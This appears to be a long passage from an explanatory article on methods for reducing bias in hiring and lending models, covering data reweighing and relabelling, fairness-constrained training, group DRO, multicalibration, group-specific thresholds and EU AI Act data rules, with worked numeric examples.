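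Loan applicants object mainly to being wrongly refused. The earlier lender refused 25% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 10% in group A, so it failed equal opportunity although its predictive values were equal. The theorems rule out equality on all three measures at once, but a lender can still have equal predictive values and equal false negative rates if its false positive rates differ. For group B, a PPV of 90% and a false negative rate of 10% would require a false positive rate of 15%, compared with 40% in group A. False positives are loans to people who cannot repay them, which hurt the borrower and the lender but are not what refused applicants object to. Reaching those figures would take a more accurate model for group B, since lowering the group's approval threshold would also let in more people who default.

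A lender also can't equalise its false negative rate across groups without knowing what it is, and it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Demographic parity can be measured without this information, which helps explain why auditors and regulators rely on it. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators first check whether base rates differ between groups, because when they do, equalising approval rates may make error rates unequal.

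## Correcting the data before training

An employer or lender that suspects its records are biased can alter them before anyone trains a model on them, which researchers call pre-processing. Pre-processing does not change the training method, so the owner can correct the records once and give them to any developer.

### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest correction is to delete the column that records sex or race, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. It achieves little when the data still contain proxies for sex or race, which in hiring can include university, language use and postcode, as Webster notes in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025).

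Suppose managers used to underrate women. A model trained on their decisions fits the records better if it scores women lower, so training favours any combination of features that identifies women, even if no single feature is a strong proxy for sex. If eleven independent features each match an applicant's sex 65% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. Deleting the two or three most revealing features may therefore do little to reduce the bias, while deleting many more removes information about who can do the job.

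Unawareness guarantees that two applicants whose files differ only in the protected attribute get the same score. But a developer who deletes the attribute from the data can no longer measure the gap between groups, so it is better to hide it from the model and keep it for testing.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders described several ways to correct records in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). Reweighing, the mildest, keeps every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. The weight for a record from group $g$ with outcome $y$ is

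$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it.

Suppose an employer hired 36 of 60 men and 12 of 40 women. The hiring rates are 60% and 30%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Overall, the employer hired 48 of 100 applicants.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
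|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 36 | 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Rejected men | 24 | 0.60 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Hired women | 12 | 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Rejected women | 28 | 0.40 × 0.52 / 0.28 = 0.743 | 20.8 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 28.8 / 60 = 48% for men and 19.2 / 40 = 48% for women. Training then minimises the weighted loss,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

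where $\ell$ is the loss on one record. A mistake about a hired woman costs twice as much as the same mistake about a hired man.

Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. If the features revealed only an applicant's sex, the model would score men 0.60 and women 0.30 on the original data, and everyone 0.48 on the weighted data. But if the job required a licence, and the employer had hired exactly the 36 men and 12 women who had one, a model that uses only the licence would make no mistakes. Its loss would be zero whatever the weights, and it would still select 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

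Reweighing assumes that men and women would have been hired at equal rates if nothing had gone wrong. Whether it is the right remedy depends on what caused the gap in hiring rates. It works well if the true rates were equal and the employer lost some of the files on hired women, because extra weight on the remaining files makes up for the missing ones, much as pollsters give extra weight to people who rarely answer surveys.

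If prejudiced managers rejected good candidates, the weights correct the totals but leave the individual decisions unchanged. A woman whom a manager wrongly turned down is still recorded as a rejection, so the model still learns that her qualities lead to rejection, although her record counts for less. If fewer of the women had relevant experience, the weights may teach the model to overestimate some applicants. An employer might accept those overestimates to achieve demographic parity, but it would then be using the weights to pursue that goal rather than to correct an error in its records.

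A newer method sets the weights record by record. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, first train an ordinary model and then estimate how removing each record $z$ would change the total loss for each group $a$:

$$I_a(z) = \sum_{j \in a} \nabla \ell(z_j)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how the loss on a record changes as the model's internal numbers change, and the matrix $H$ is the curvature of the average loss. The simpler version of the method identifies records whose removal would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's, gives them all the same reduced weight, and retrains the model. A second version sets a separate weight for each record.

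Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, the simpler version cut the gap by more than half in 17 of 28 cases, and the second version in 19. But both versions use the recorded outcomes to decide which records are harmful, so if those outcomes are biased, the estimated influence of each record is too.

### Changing labels and resampling

Kamiran and Calders's "massaging" changes the labels themselves. It first trains a model on the original records to rank everyone by their chance of being hired. It then relabels the highest-ranked rejected women as hired and the same number of the lowest-ranked hired men as rejected. The number of swaps that equalises the rates is

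$$M = \frac{n_w h_m - n_m h_w}{n},$$

where $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of men and women, $h_m$ and $h_w$ the numbers hired, and $n$ the total. In the example, $M$ is (40 × 36 − 60 × 12) / 100 = 7.2. After seven swaps the records show 29 of 60 men and 19 of 40 women as hired, or 48.3% and 47.5%, and the overall number hired is still 48.

Massaging suits records in which biased managers decided the close cases. Its weakness is that it ranks people with a model trained on those managers' decisions. If the managers undervalued part-time experience, women with that experience will rank low and won't be among the seven whose labels are changed.

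Resampling approximates reweighing by copying and dropping records, which is useful when the training software does not accept weights. An employer could draw 29 hired men, 31 rejected men, 19 hired women and 21 rejected women, which involves dropping seven hired men and repeating seven hired women. A cruder version only deletes records. To raise the women's hiring rate to the men's 60%, the employer would have to delete 20 of the 28 rejected women, halving the number of women in the training data.

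Copies add no information, and a flexible model may simply memorise the repeated people. Synthetic examples are meant to avoid this. SMOTE, a popular method, takes two similar records with the same outcome and creates a new one at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \quad 0 \leq u \leq 1.$$

If one hired woman has four years' experience and a test score of 70, and another has eight years and 80, the record halfway between them describes a woman with six years' experience and a score of 75. All the new records lie between the 12 real ones, so they add no information about successful women unlike those 12. The method also assumes that an employer would have hired the invented woman, which may be wrong if the job has a strict requirement that she lacks. Yang and colleagues prefer weights partly because some settings do not permit altered data.

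### Repairing the features

*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) changes the features instead of the labels. The method treats any decision as a guess about group membership. In the hiring example, someone who guessed "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected would be right about 60% of the men and 70% of the women, an average of 65%. If nothing in the features helped to predict sex, no model using those features could select men and women at different rates, except by chance.

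Their disparate impact remover therefore gives every group the same distribution of each feature, while keeping people in the same order within their group. Someone at a given percentile of their own group receives the median of the groups' values at that percentile. This invented example uses aptitude test scores.

| Percentile within own group | Men's score | Women's score | Repaired score for both |
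|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 50th | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| 75th | 80 | 70 | 75 |

A partial repair moves each score only part of the way toward the new value, which preserves more of the original information but leaves some of the gap.

In the table, a man and a woman who both scored 60 end up with 55 and 65. This is reasonable if the test understates women's ability by 10 points, and unfair to the man if it does not. The system also has to know each new applicant's sex to repair the score. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so this repair would probably be illegal there.

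Repairing features one at a time can also leave proxies in place. Suppose age and years of experience rise together for men, while many women have less experience than their age would suggest because of career breaks. After the repair, men and women have the same distribution of ages and the same distribution of years of experience, but a large mismatch between an applicant's age and experience still suggests that the applicant is a woman.

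### Representations that hide the group

A learned representation replaces all the features together. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea. Its method turns each person's features into proportions showing how closely the person resembles each of a small number of artificial profiles, called prototypes. An applicant might become 70% prototype 1, 20% prototype 2 and 10% prototype 3.

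The method learns the prototypes by minimising three quantities at once:

$$L = A_z \sum_k \left|m_k^{\text{men}} - m_k^{\text{women}}\right| + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.$$

In the first term, $m_k$ is a group's average proportion of prototype $k$, so the term is zero when men and women have the same average mix. $L_x$ measures how badly the proportions reconstruct the original features, and $L_y$ measures how badly they predict the outcome. The developer weights the three terms with $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$.

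Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the average of these, weighted by the person's proportions. The first term therefore limits the gap between the groups' average scores. If men's average proportions for three prototypes are 50%, 30% and 20%, and women's are 46%, 32% and 22%, the differences add up to 8 percentage points, so the average scores can differ by at most half of that, or 4 points.

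Equal averages do not completely hide which group a person belongs to. Suppose half the men are entirely prototype 1 and half entirely prototype 2, while every woman is an even mixture of the two. The averages match, yet anyone could tell the men from the women by their mixtures. Selection rates could also differ widely. If the prototypes score 0.9 and 0.3, every woman scores 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 selects half the men and none of the women.

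A representation can also fail in the opposite way, by hiding so much that the model can't judge anyone properly. Webster found a similar problem in an audit of eight AI résumé-screening platforms. Several that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

### A test with equivalent applicants

Developers usually test a corrected model on records from the same source as the training data. If managers' prejudice affected the training labels, it also affected the test labels. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) examined how misleading such tests can be, using an experiment in which the applicants were equally qualified by design.

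In that experiment, economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age. Sariola and colleagues combined applicants aged about 50 and 65 into one "older" group. Employers called back 14% of this group, compared with 19% of applicants aged about 30. Without age discrimination, the two rates should have been about the same.

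The researchers trained models to predict callbacks and had each model select the top 16% of applicants. They equalised the two age groups' callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting records of older applicants who had received no callback. By the study's counts, this means deleting about 29% of those records.

They also built a second set of labels, from which they tried to remove the discrimination. For each résumé, they estimated how much the chance of a callback would rise if the applicant were young instead of older. They then changed callbacks to rejections for young applicants who seemed to have been called back because of their age, and rejections to callbacks for the same number of older applicants, until both groups had the same callback rate. This resembles massaging, except that it changes decisions in which age seemed to matter instead of close calls. It takes about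 400 changes in each direction, or 2% of all the labels.

The table shows the gap in false positive rates for a random forest model. A false positive is an applicant whom the model selected but whose label is "no callback". A positive gap means the model favours young applicants. For the last column, the researchers first removed older applicants with callbacks to double the discrimination in the data.

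| Training data | Test labels | Original data | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised by deletion | As recorded | −3.1 points | −3.8 points |
| Equalised by deletion | Corrected | +4.2 points | +13.3 points |
| Corrected labels | Corrected | +1.7 points | +4.9 points |

Equalising the data seemed to have removed the bias, and even to have tilted the model slightly towards older applicants, when the model was tested against the recorded labels, but it still favoured younger applicants when tested against the corrected ones. With a neural network, that gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

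A hypothetical example from the paper shows how this can happen. Employers rejected 100 young and 100 older applicants, and a model selects 30 of the young applicants and 20 of the older ones, so the groups' false positive rates differ by 10 percentage points. Suppose 20 of the older applicants deserved a callback, and the model had selected 15 of them. Those 15 selections were correct, so the older group's false positive rate falls to 5 of 80, or 6%. If another 20 young applicants got callbacks they did not deserve, and the model selected 15 of those, the young group's rate rises to 45 of 120, or 38%. The gap grows to 31 points even though the model's decisions are the same.

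The problem grew when the groups also differed in a skill that employers favoured. The researchers resampled the data so that 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network trained on equalised data then showed a gap of 11 points against young applicants when measured with the recorded labels, but 27 points against older applicants when measured with the corrected ones.

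The warning about biased test labels is sound, but there are reasons to doubt the exact figures. About 400 label changes in each direction could move the random forest's gap by at most 5.5 points, even if the model had selected every relabelled applicant. The reported change is 7.3 points, so something besides the new labels must have differed between the two tests. As outlined in the paper, the relabelling procedure also picks the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least, which contradicts its stated aim and may be a misprint. The model behind the good result in the last row has an advantage, because the same procedure corrected both its training and test labels. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of the applicants' true quality.

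Because the résumés were equivalent by design, the researchers could have used a simpler check that requires no labels, comparing the share of each age group that the model selected. An employer can't do this with its own applicants, because they differ in more than age, but it could run matched fictitious résumés through its model.

### What EU law requires and permits

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", and must suit the people and places the system is meant for. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

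The US hospital algorithm that used costs to stand in for illness would have been biased even with representative data. A less prominent part of Article 10 addresses this problem more directly, by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of such an algorithm would have to state that it was treating cost as a measure of need. Ceccon and colleagues found in their experiments that wrong labels were more harmful than people missing from the data. They point out that the law does not specify how developers should detect and correct bias in practice.

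None of these duties applied as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

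The permission to use sensitive data, by contrast, is already in force. Reweighing and most of the other methods require data on each person's group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The July regulation moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. It doesn't require this wider group to look for bias.

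The permission covers only what is "strictly necessary". An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, record its reasons, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions suit reweighing better than the disparate impact remover. Reweighing needs the sensitive data only during training, so a developer can delete them afterwards. The disparate impact remover needs every new applicant's group, which is hard to reconcile with deletion. A company that deletes the data may also have to collect them again to recheck its model a year later. The ban on sharing could keep the data from outside researchers like those who discovered the hospital algorithm's bias.

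## Correcting the model during training

In-processing methods change the goal of training rather than the data. Ordinary training minimises only the average error, so it does not penalise a gap between groups. The simplest correction is to add a penalty for that gap.

### Putting a price on the gap

The developer adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\min_f \ \text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{gap}(f).$$

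The gap can be the difference in selection rates, false negative rates, or whatever else the chosen fairness criterion compares. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Suppose there are only two models to choose from.

| | Error | Gap | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20 points | **12.0** | 14.0 |
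| Model 2 | 12% | 5 points | 12.5 | **13.0** |

Training picks model 1 at the lower weight and model 2 at the higher one. The choice changes at a weight of 2/15, or about 0.13, because model 2's error is 2 points higher than model 1's and its gap is 15 points smaller.

Developers rarely know in advance what gap a given weight will produce. A hard constraint sets the limit directly:

$$\min_f \ \text{error}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(f) \leq c.$$

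If the limit is 10 points, only model 2 qualifies. But a lender could use model 1 for a random third of applicants and model 2 for the rest. If both models favour the same group, the gap is 10 points and the error is 11.3%, lower than with model 2 alone. The drawback is that an applicant's result may depend on which model they are randomly assigned.

Some methods produce a range of models and let the people responsible for the system choose among them. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) searches over the settings of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and over the share of training records in which it flips the protected attribute. It keeps the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in selection rates.

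Selection rates are hard to penalise directly because they change only when someone's score crosses the threshold. A small adjustment to the model usually has no effect on them, so it doesn't show which direction would help. Many methods therefore penalise a smoother measure, such as the correlation between scores and the protected attribute. But two groups with the same average score can have very different selection rates, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small gap in selection rates.

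### Raising the price until the gap closes

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid this problem by turning the constrained task into a series of ordinary training runs. They describe the method as a game between a learner, which trains classifiers, and a second player, which sets a price for breaking each constraint. For demographic parity between men and women, it works as follows:

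1. The price for selecting men too often starts out equal to the price for selecting them too rarely, so the two cancel out.
2. The learner adds the net price to the cost of each decision and trains a classifier that minimises the total cost.
3. The second player measures the classifier's selection rates and raises the price of any constraint it broke. Prices grow exponentially with the accumulated violation.
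4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its average choice. The finished system picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

Suppose there are as many men as women, and the penalty currently adds 0.1 to the loss for selecting a man and subtracts 0.1 for selecting a woman. An ordinary mistake adds 1. Each record's weight is the difference in loss between the two possible decisions.

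| Record | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, hired | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Man, rejected | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Woman, hired | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Woman, rejected | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the features reveal an applicant's sex, the best classifier with these penalties selects men whose chance of being suitable is above 55% and women whose chance is above 45%. The method can therefore produce the separate thresholds that Corbett-Davies and Goel oppose, even though nobody set them explicitly.

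The weights resemble those in reweighing, but they also depend on the classifier's decisions. Reweighing could not change a model that used only the licence when an employer had hired exactly the applicants with a licence. With this method, the penalty for violating the fairness constraint would keep rising. Once it reduced the loss for selecting a woman by more than 1, selecting a woman whom the employer had rejected would produce a lower loss than rejecting her, so the learner would treat her as someone to hire.

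Agarwal and colleagues prove that the finished system is nearly as accurate as the best random mixture of classifiers that satisfies the constraints. For most types of model, the shortfall in accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. The system may also exceed the permitted gap by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of records from a given group, so reducing this excess tenfold takes a hundred times as many records from that group. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, which training software for complex models can only approximate. The method also can't enforce calibration or predictive parity, because those criteria compare people who received the same score or decision, and the classifier determines who those people are.

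The method needs the protected attribute during training but not to make decisions. In tests on four datasets, it greatly reduced the gaps, usually with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data. A developer who doesn't want random decisions can try a range of penalties for the gaps and keep one of the resulting classifiers. This works well for two groups, but with four groups the search covers three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which is impractical.

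Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the method to decisions with more than two possible outcomes, such as a low, medium or high admission score. Demographic parity then requires every group to have the same chance of each outcome. In each round, the algorithm calculates a weight for each possible outcome of each record, relabels the record with the outcome that has the largest positive weight, and trains a classifier on the result. The distance from the best solution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

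The extension reduced the gaps on all seven multi-class datasets tested, one of which treats red or white wine as the protected attribute. Accuracy held up on most of them but fell slightly on the two with the most classes. The researchers also enforced demographic parity and equalized odds together. When base rates differ between groups, satisfying both exactly would make a classifier useless, so the method has to allow some inequality. On three two-class datasets, the combined version reduced every gap measured, though usually by less than a version targeting only that gap. Enforcing only demographic parity widened the gaps in error rates between men and women on the Adult income data.

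### A second network that guesses the group

Adversarial debiasing replaces the explicit constraint with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor for the main task alongside an "adversary" that predicts each person's group from the predictor's output. If that output doesn't improve the adversary's predictions, it contains no usable information about the group.

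The fairness criterion that the method enforces depends on the adversary's inputs and training data. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the predictor has to remove from its predictions only the information about the group that the label doesn't already provide. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people who have the outcome.

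At each step, training adjusts the predictor's internal numbers $W$ by moving against

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A,$$

where $L_P$ is the predictor's loss and $L_A$ is the adversary's. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of that improvement that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that better predictions don't also make the group easier to guess. The third makes the adversary's task harder, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly.

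In a small simulation, each person has a group $r$, which is 0 or 1, and a feature $u$ that is one point higher on average in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on $0.7u + 0.7r$, which favours group 1 both directly and through $u$. Deleting $r$ would have removed only the direct advantage. Training with the adversary produced a score based on $0.6u - 0.6r$, plus a constant. The model used $r$ to subtract group 1's average lead in $u$, which it could not have done if the developer had deleted $r$.

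Zhang and colleagues enforced equalized odds on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| **False negative rate** | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| High earners found | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |

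The remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women than before and 222 fewer high-earning men, so the false negative rates converged almost entirely because men's results got worse.

The method is also hard to run. Zhang and colleagues call the training "touchy" because poor settings quickly make it fail. Their first models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they increased $\alpha$ gradually during training. Their proof that the method reaches the chosen criterion relies on assumptions that neural networks don't usually meet. It also requires a strong adversary, since a weak one may fail to guess the group even when the output reveals it. A developer should therefore measure the gap in the final decisions instead of relying on the adversary's failure.

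### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) doesn't compare groups with each other. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_f \ \max_g \ L_g(f).$$

In the earlier two-cutoff example, the worse-served group's error is 30% with cutoff A and 14% with cutoff B, so B scores better on this objective even if the minority supplies only 1% of the records. Raising the better-served group's error does not improve the score unless doing so lowers the worse-served group's error.

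*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of groups with high loss, then updates the model using the weighted records. This adds less than 5% to training time.

With large neural networks, this objective may achieve nothing on its own. Such a network can fit every training record almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and no group has a high loss left to reduce. The failures appear only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues showed this by training models to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a model could learn to associate blond hair with women.

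| Accuracy on new photographs | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large internal numbers | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Training stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

The penalty and early stopping are both forms of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A regularised model can't fit every record, and with ordinary training it fits the rare group poorly. Group DRO guards against this. Regularisation without group DRO made results for the worst-performing group even worse.

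Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and use. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, to each group's training loss, so that training puts more weight on smaller groups. On a set of bird photographs in which the smallest group had only 56 images, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, larger groups did worse.

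Giving rare groups a fixed, higher weight from the start is simpler than group DRO and often nearly as good. On CelebA, it raised accuracy for the worst group to 83.3%, compared with 88.9% for the best version of group DRO. But in judging whether one sentence contradicts another, fixed weights left the worst group at 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%) and well below group DRO (77.7%). The model had fitted the rarest group very closely at the expense of the others.

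Group DRO is less suitable when the worst group's error is mostly noise, which no model could remove. That group would have the highest loss whatever the model did, so improving results for other groups would not improve the objective.

### Unfairness to combinations of groups

All these methods protect only the groups that the developer names. Suppose an employer's model satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, and 250 people of each combination apply.

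| Selected | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| White | 50 of 250 | 200 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| **Total** | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

A model can select 50% of men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but only 20% of Black women compared with 80% of white women, an impact ratio of 0.25. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe an extreme version in which a classifier selects every Black man and white woman and nobody else. They named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can arise unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research in which reweighting, adversarial debiasing and corrections made after training often satisfied a fairness criterion for each attribute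 separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

The list of groups soon becomes too long if it includes every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups if each group is defined by all ten, and 59,048 if a group can be defined by one or more of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is guaranteed to work, but ordinary training software can often find it in practice. An auditor can train a model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone, and any pattern it detects points to a group that the system treats differently.

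Kearns and colleagues built this search into training. Their method resembles the reductions method, but in each round an auditor looks for the group with the largest violation instead of checking a fixed list. On US data about communities and crime, they approximately equalised false positive rates across every group that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define.

No method can protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that a simple rule can describe, and multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. A 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap for half the population. The weighting keeps chance differences in tiny groups from dominating, but gives the smallest groups the least protection. Ferrara proposes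 calculating the smallest gap an audit could detect for a group of a given size, so that auditors don't mistake a lack of data for evidence of fairness.

### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require a score to be calibrated in every group in a large collection $\mathcal{C}$, whose groups may overlap. For each group $S$ and each score $v$,

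$$\left| P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = v,\ S) - v \right| \leq \alpha,$$

apart from a small fraction of each group's members.

Under ordinary calibration, a score can be accurate on average for a group but wrong for parts of it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group B would repay a loan, and a lender gives all 1,000 a score of 60%. The score is calibrated for group B. But if half of the group have steady jobs and repay 80% of the time, while the others repay 40% of the time, a lender with a threshold of 70% will refuse many good borrowers. Multicalibration prevents this if its collection of groups includes "members of group B with steady jobs", because that group's average score must then be close to 80%.

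The algorithm starts with any set of scores and looks for a group and a score level where the average prediction is wrong by more than $\alpha$. It shifts those predictions by the amount of the error and repeats the search until it finds no more such errors. It has to stop because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Correcting an error of 20 points for 5% of people lowers the average squared error by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002, so at most 500 such corrections are possible before the error reaches zero.

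Multicalibration conflicts less with accuracy than equalized odds does, but it doesn't equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so equalising error rates could mean understating their risk. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions within each population, so the company can't rely on ancestry alone.

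The guarantee applies to recorded outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not correct unfair data. The US hospital algorithm could have been multicalibrated for cost and still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Small groups make multicalibration expensive. If the smallest group is a share $\gamma$ of the population, the number of records that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows in proportion to

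$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\, \gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Increasing the number of groups from a thousand to a million only doubles this figure. Reducing the smallest group from 10% of the population to 1% multiplies it by about 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45. These are upper limits, but small groups are still hard to measure accurately. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 records has 100 members. If they are spread evenly over ten score levels, each level has ten people, and an outcome rate measured on ten people can easily be wrong by 15 percentage points.

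### Whether multicalibration improves on ordinary training

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran about 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets of tables, images and text. Multicalibration algorithms usually need records held back from the original model's training. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained the ordinary models on those records too. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, and needed no correction. Multicalibration could help poorly calibrated models and large image and language models.

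*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some tasks, simpler methods for ordinary calibration gave better calibration within groups than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step. One such method is isotonic regression, which adjusts scores without changing the order in which they rank people. But ordinary calibration doesn't always help. In one test on CelebA photographs in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), two standard ways of rescaling scores raised the error within groups from 0.0033 to 0.0043 and 0.0060, while a multicalibration step left it unchanged.

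The most favourable results come from Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have rarely used multicalibration because earlier methods required a list of groups, ran slowly on large datasets and could make predictions worse. Its method needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of decision trees on those features and the model's current score to find combinations of feature values and scores where the model is wrong. After each round it checks the loss on separate data, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

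In live tests at Meta, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method of rescaling scores, for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it improved overall calibration in 86% and lowered prediction loss in 89%. These figures measure performance across all users, so they don't show whether predictions improved for any particular group.

The amount of data may explain much of the difference between Meta's results and those of Hansen and colleagues. A company with millions of records loses little accuracy by holding some back, but a hospital with 2,000 patients may lose more accuracy by training on fewer records than it gains from the correction. Such a hospital would do better to train on most of its data and use a small test set to check calibration in the groups large enough to measure.

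## Correcting decisions after training

Post-processing changes how a trained model's scores become decisions, without changing the model itself. It suits an institution that buys a model from a vendor and can't retrain it. The usual method is to give each group its own threshold.

### A separate threshold for each group

The lender in the first example approved 90% of the creditworthy applicants in group A but only 75% of those in group B. It can reach equal opportunity by lowering group B's threshold. Suppose that of the next 180 applicants in line, 90 would repay and 90 would default.

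| Group B | Same threshold as A | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 450 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Would default, approved | 50 of 400 | 140 of 400 |
| **False negative rate** | 25% | 10% |
| **False positive rate** | 12.5% | 35% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 90% | 79% |

Ninety more creditworthy people get a loan, but 90 borrowers default, which harms both them and the lender. The lender could also reach equal opportunity by raising group A's threshold until it refused 25% of that group's creditworthy applicants, 120 more than before. This is called levelling down, because it makes results worse for one group without improving them for the other.

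Equal opportunity permits either choice. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who introduced both equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pick the thresholds that minimise the total cost of mistakes while satisfying equal opportunity. The result therefore depends on how costly the lender considers each kind of mistake. If it counts a default as far more costly than a lost customer, the thresholds will tend to be stricter.

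### Matching both error rates with a lottery

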